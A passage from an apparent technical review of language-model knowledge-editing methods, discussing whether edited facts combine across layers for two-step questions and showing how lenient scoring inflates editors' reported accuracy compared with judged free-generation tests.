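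The choice of layers provides another rough check on whether edited facts combine in the weights. Within a single pass, a later layer can use the first fact only if an earlier layer has already supplied it. On LLaMA-3, UltraEdit changes matrices from layer 11 to layer 24, so an earlier edited layer could supply the first fact to a later one. On Mistral, it changes only layers 29 and 30. If facts were combining this way, LLaMA-3 should show the larger two-step gain relative to similar facts, but it doesn't.

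The same reasoning suggests a limit for WISE, HoReN and MEMOIR, which keep all their edits in one layer. Once that layer has produced "iPod", no later layer can supply the edited maker. The model could still combine the facts if it wrote out the first answer before continuing and the router then recognized the second question.

Thede and colleagues present one piece of evidence that models can combine facts from their original training. Unedited models answered two-step questions more accurately when they knew the second fact. But the two-step question and the question about the second fact have the same answer, so a model that tends to guess "Apple" would get both right whenever that is the answer, without any reasoning.

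A better test would use only the two-step questions for which the edited model answers both single questions correctly, and compare its accuracy on them with its accuracy on pairs of facts from original training. The published averages don't separate out these questions. They show that damaged weights make two-step answers worse, but they don't clearly show that edits in the weights combine better than edits in a separate store.

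### Scores when the model writes its own answers

Most of these percentages come from the lenient scoring that Yang and colleagues criticized in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (ACL 2025). In their single-edit tests, lenient scoring inflated the results of GRACE and WISE far more than those of ROME.

Gu and colleagues also ran their judged test on editors besides UltraEdit, after 20,000 ZsRE edits. Each model wrote up to 512 tokens, and an answer counted as wrong if it contradicted the target or kept repeating itself. The table gives the percentage of edited questions each model answered correctly under both methods.

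| Editor | LLaMA-3, usual scoring | LLaMA-3, judged | Mistral, usual scoring | Mistral, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 52.9 | 85.3 | 24.5 |
| RLEdit | 91.3 | 47.1 | 72.6 | 7.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.3 | 58.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 40.9 | 8.9 | 34.0 | 0.9 |

The inflation affects both side-memory and weight editors. WISE, a side-memory editor, lost more than three-quarters of its score on LLaMA-3, and RLEdit, a weight editor, lost almost nine-tenths of its score on Mistral. The ranking on LLaMA-3 also changed, with AlphaEdit well behind UltraEdit and RLEdit under the usual scoring but ahead of both when the model wrote freely.

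Some of the lost answers probably began correctly and then went wrong, as many did in the tests by Yang and colleagues. An editor could try to prevent this by training the model to stop after the answer. This training would not help GRACE when added instructions keep the codebook from finding a match. MEMOIR may also be sensitive to added instructions, because it averages activations over the whole prompt when it chooses a mask.

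When Fang and colleagues score HoReN, they let the model continue from its own output but stop it after as many tokens as the target contains. HoReN's reliability score of 0.99 on WikiBigEdit therefore means that the answer starts correctly, but the score doesn't account for anything false the model would write next, which an ordinary user would see.

Gu and colleagues limited the judged test to ZsRE because of its cost. Their WikiBigEdit results, including those on two-step questions, use the usual scoring.
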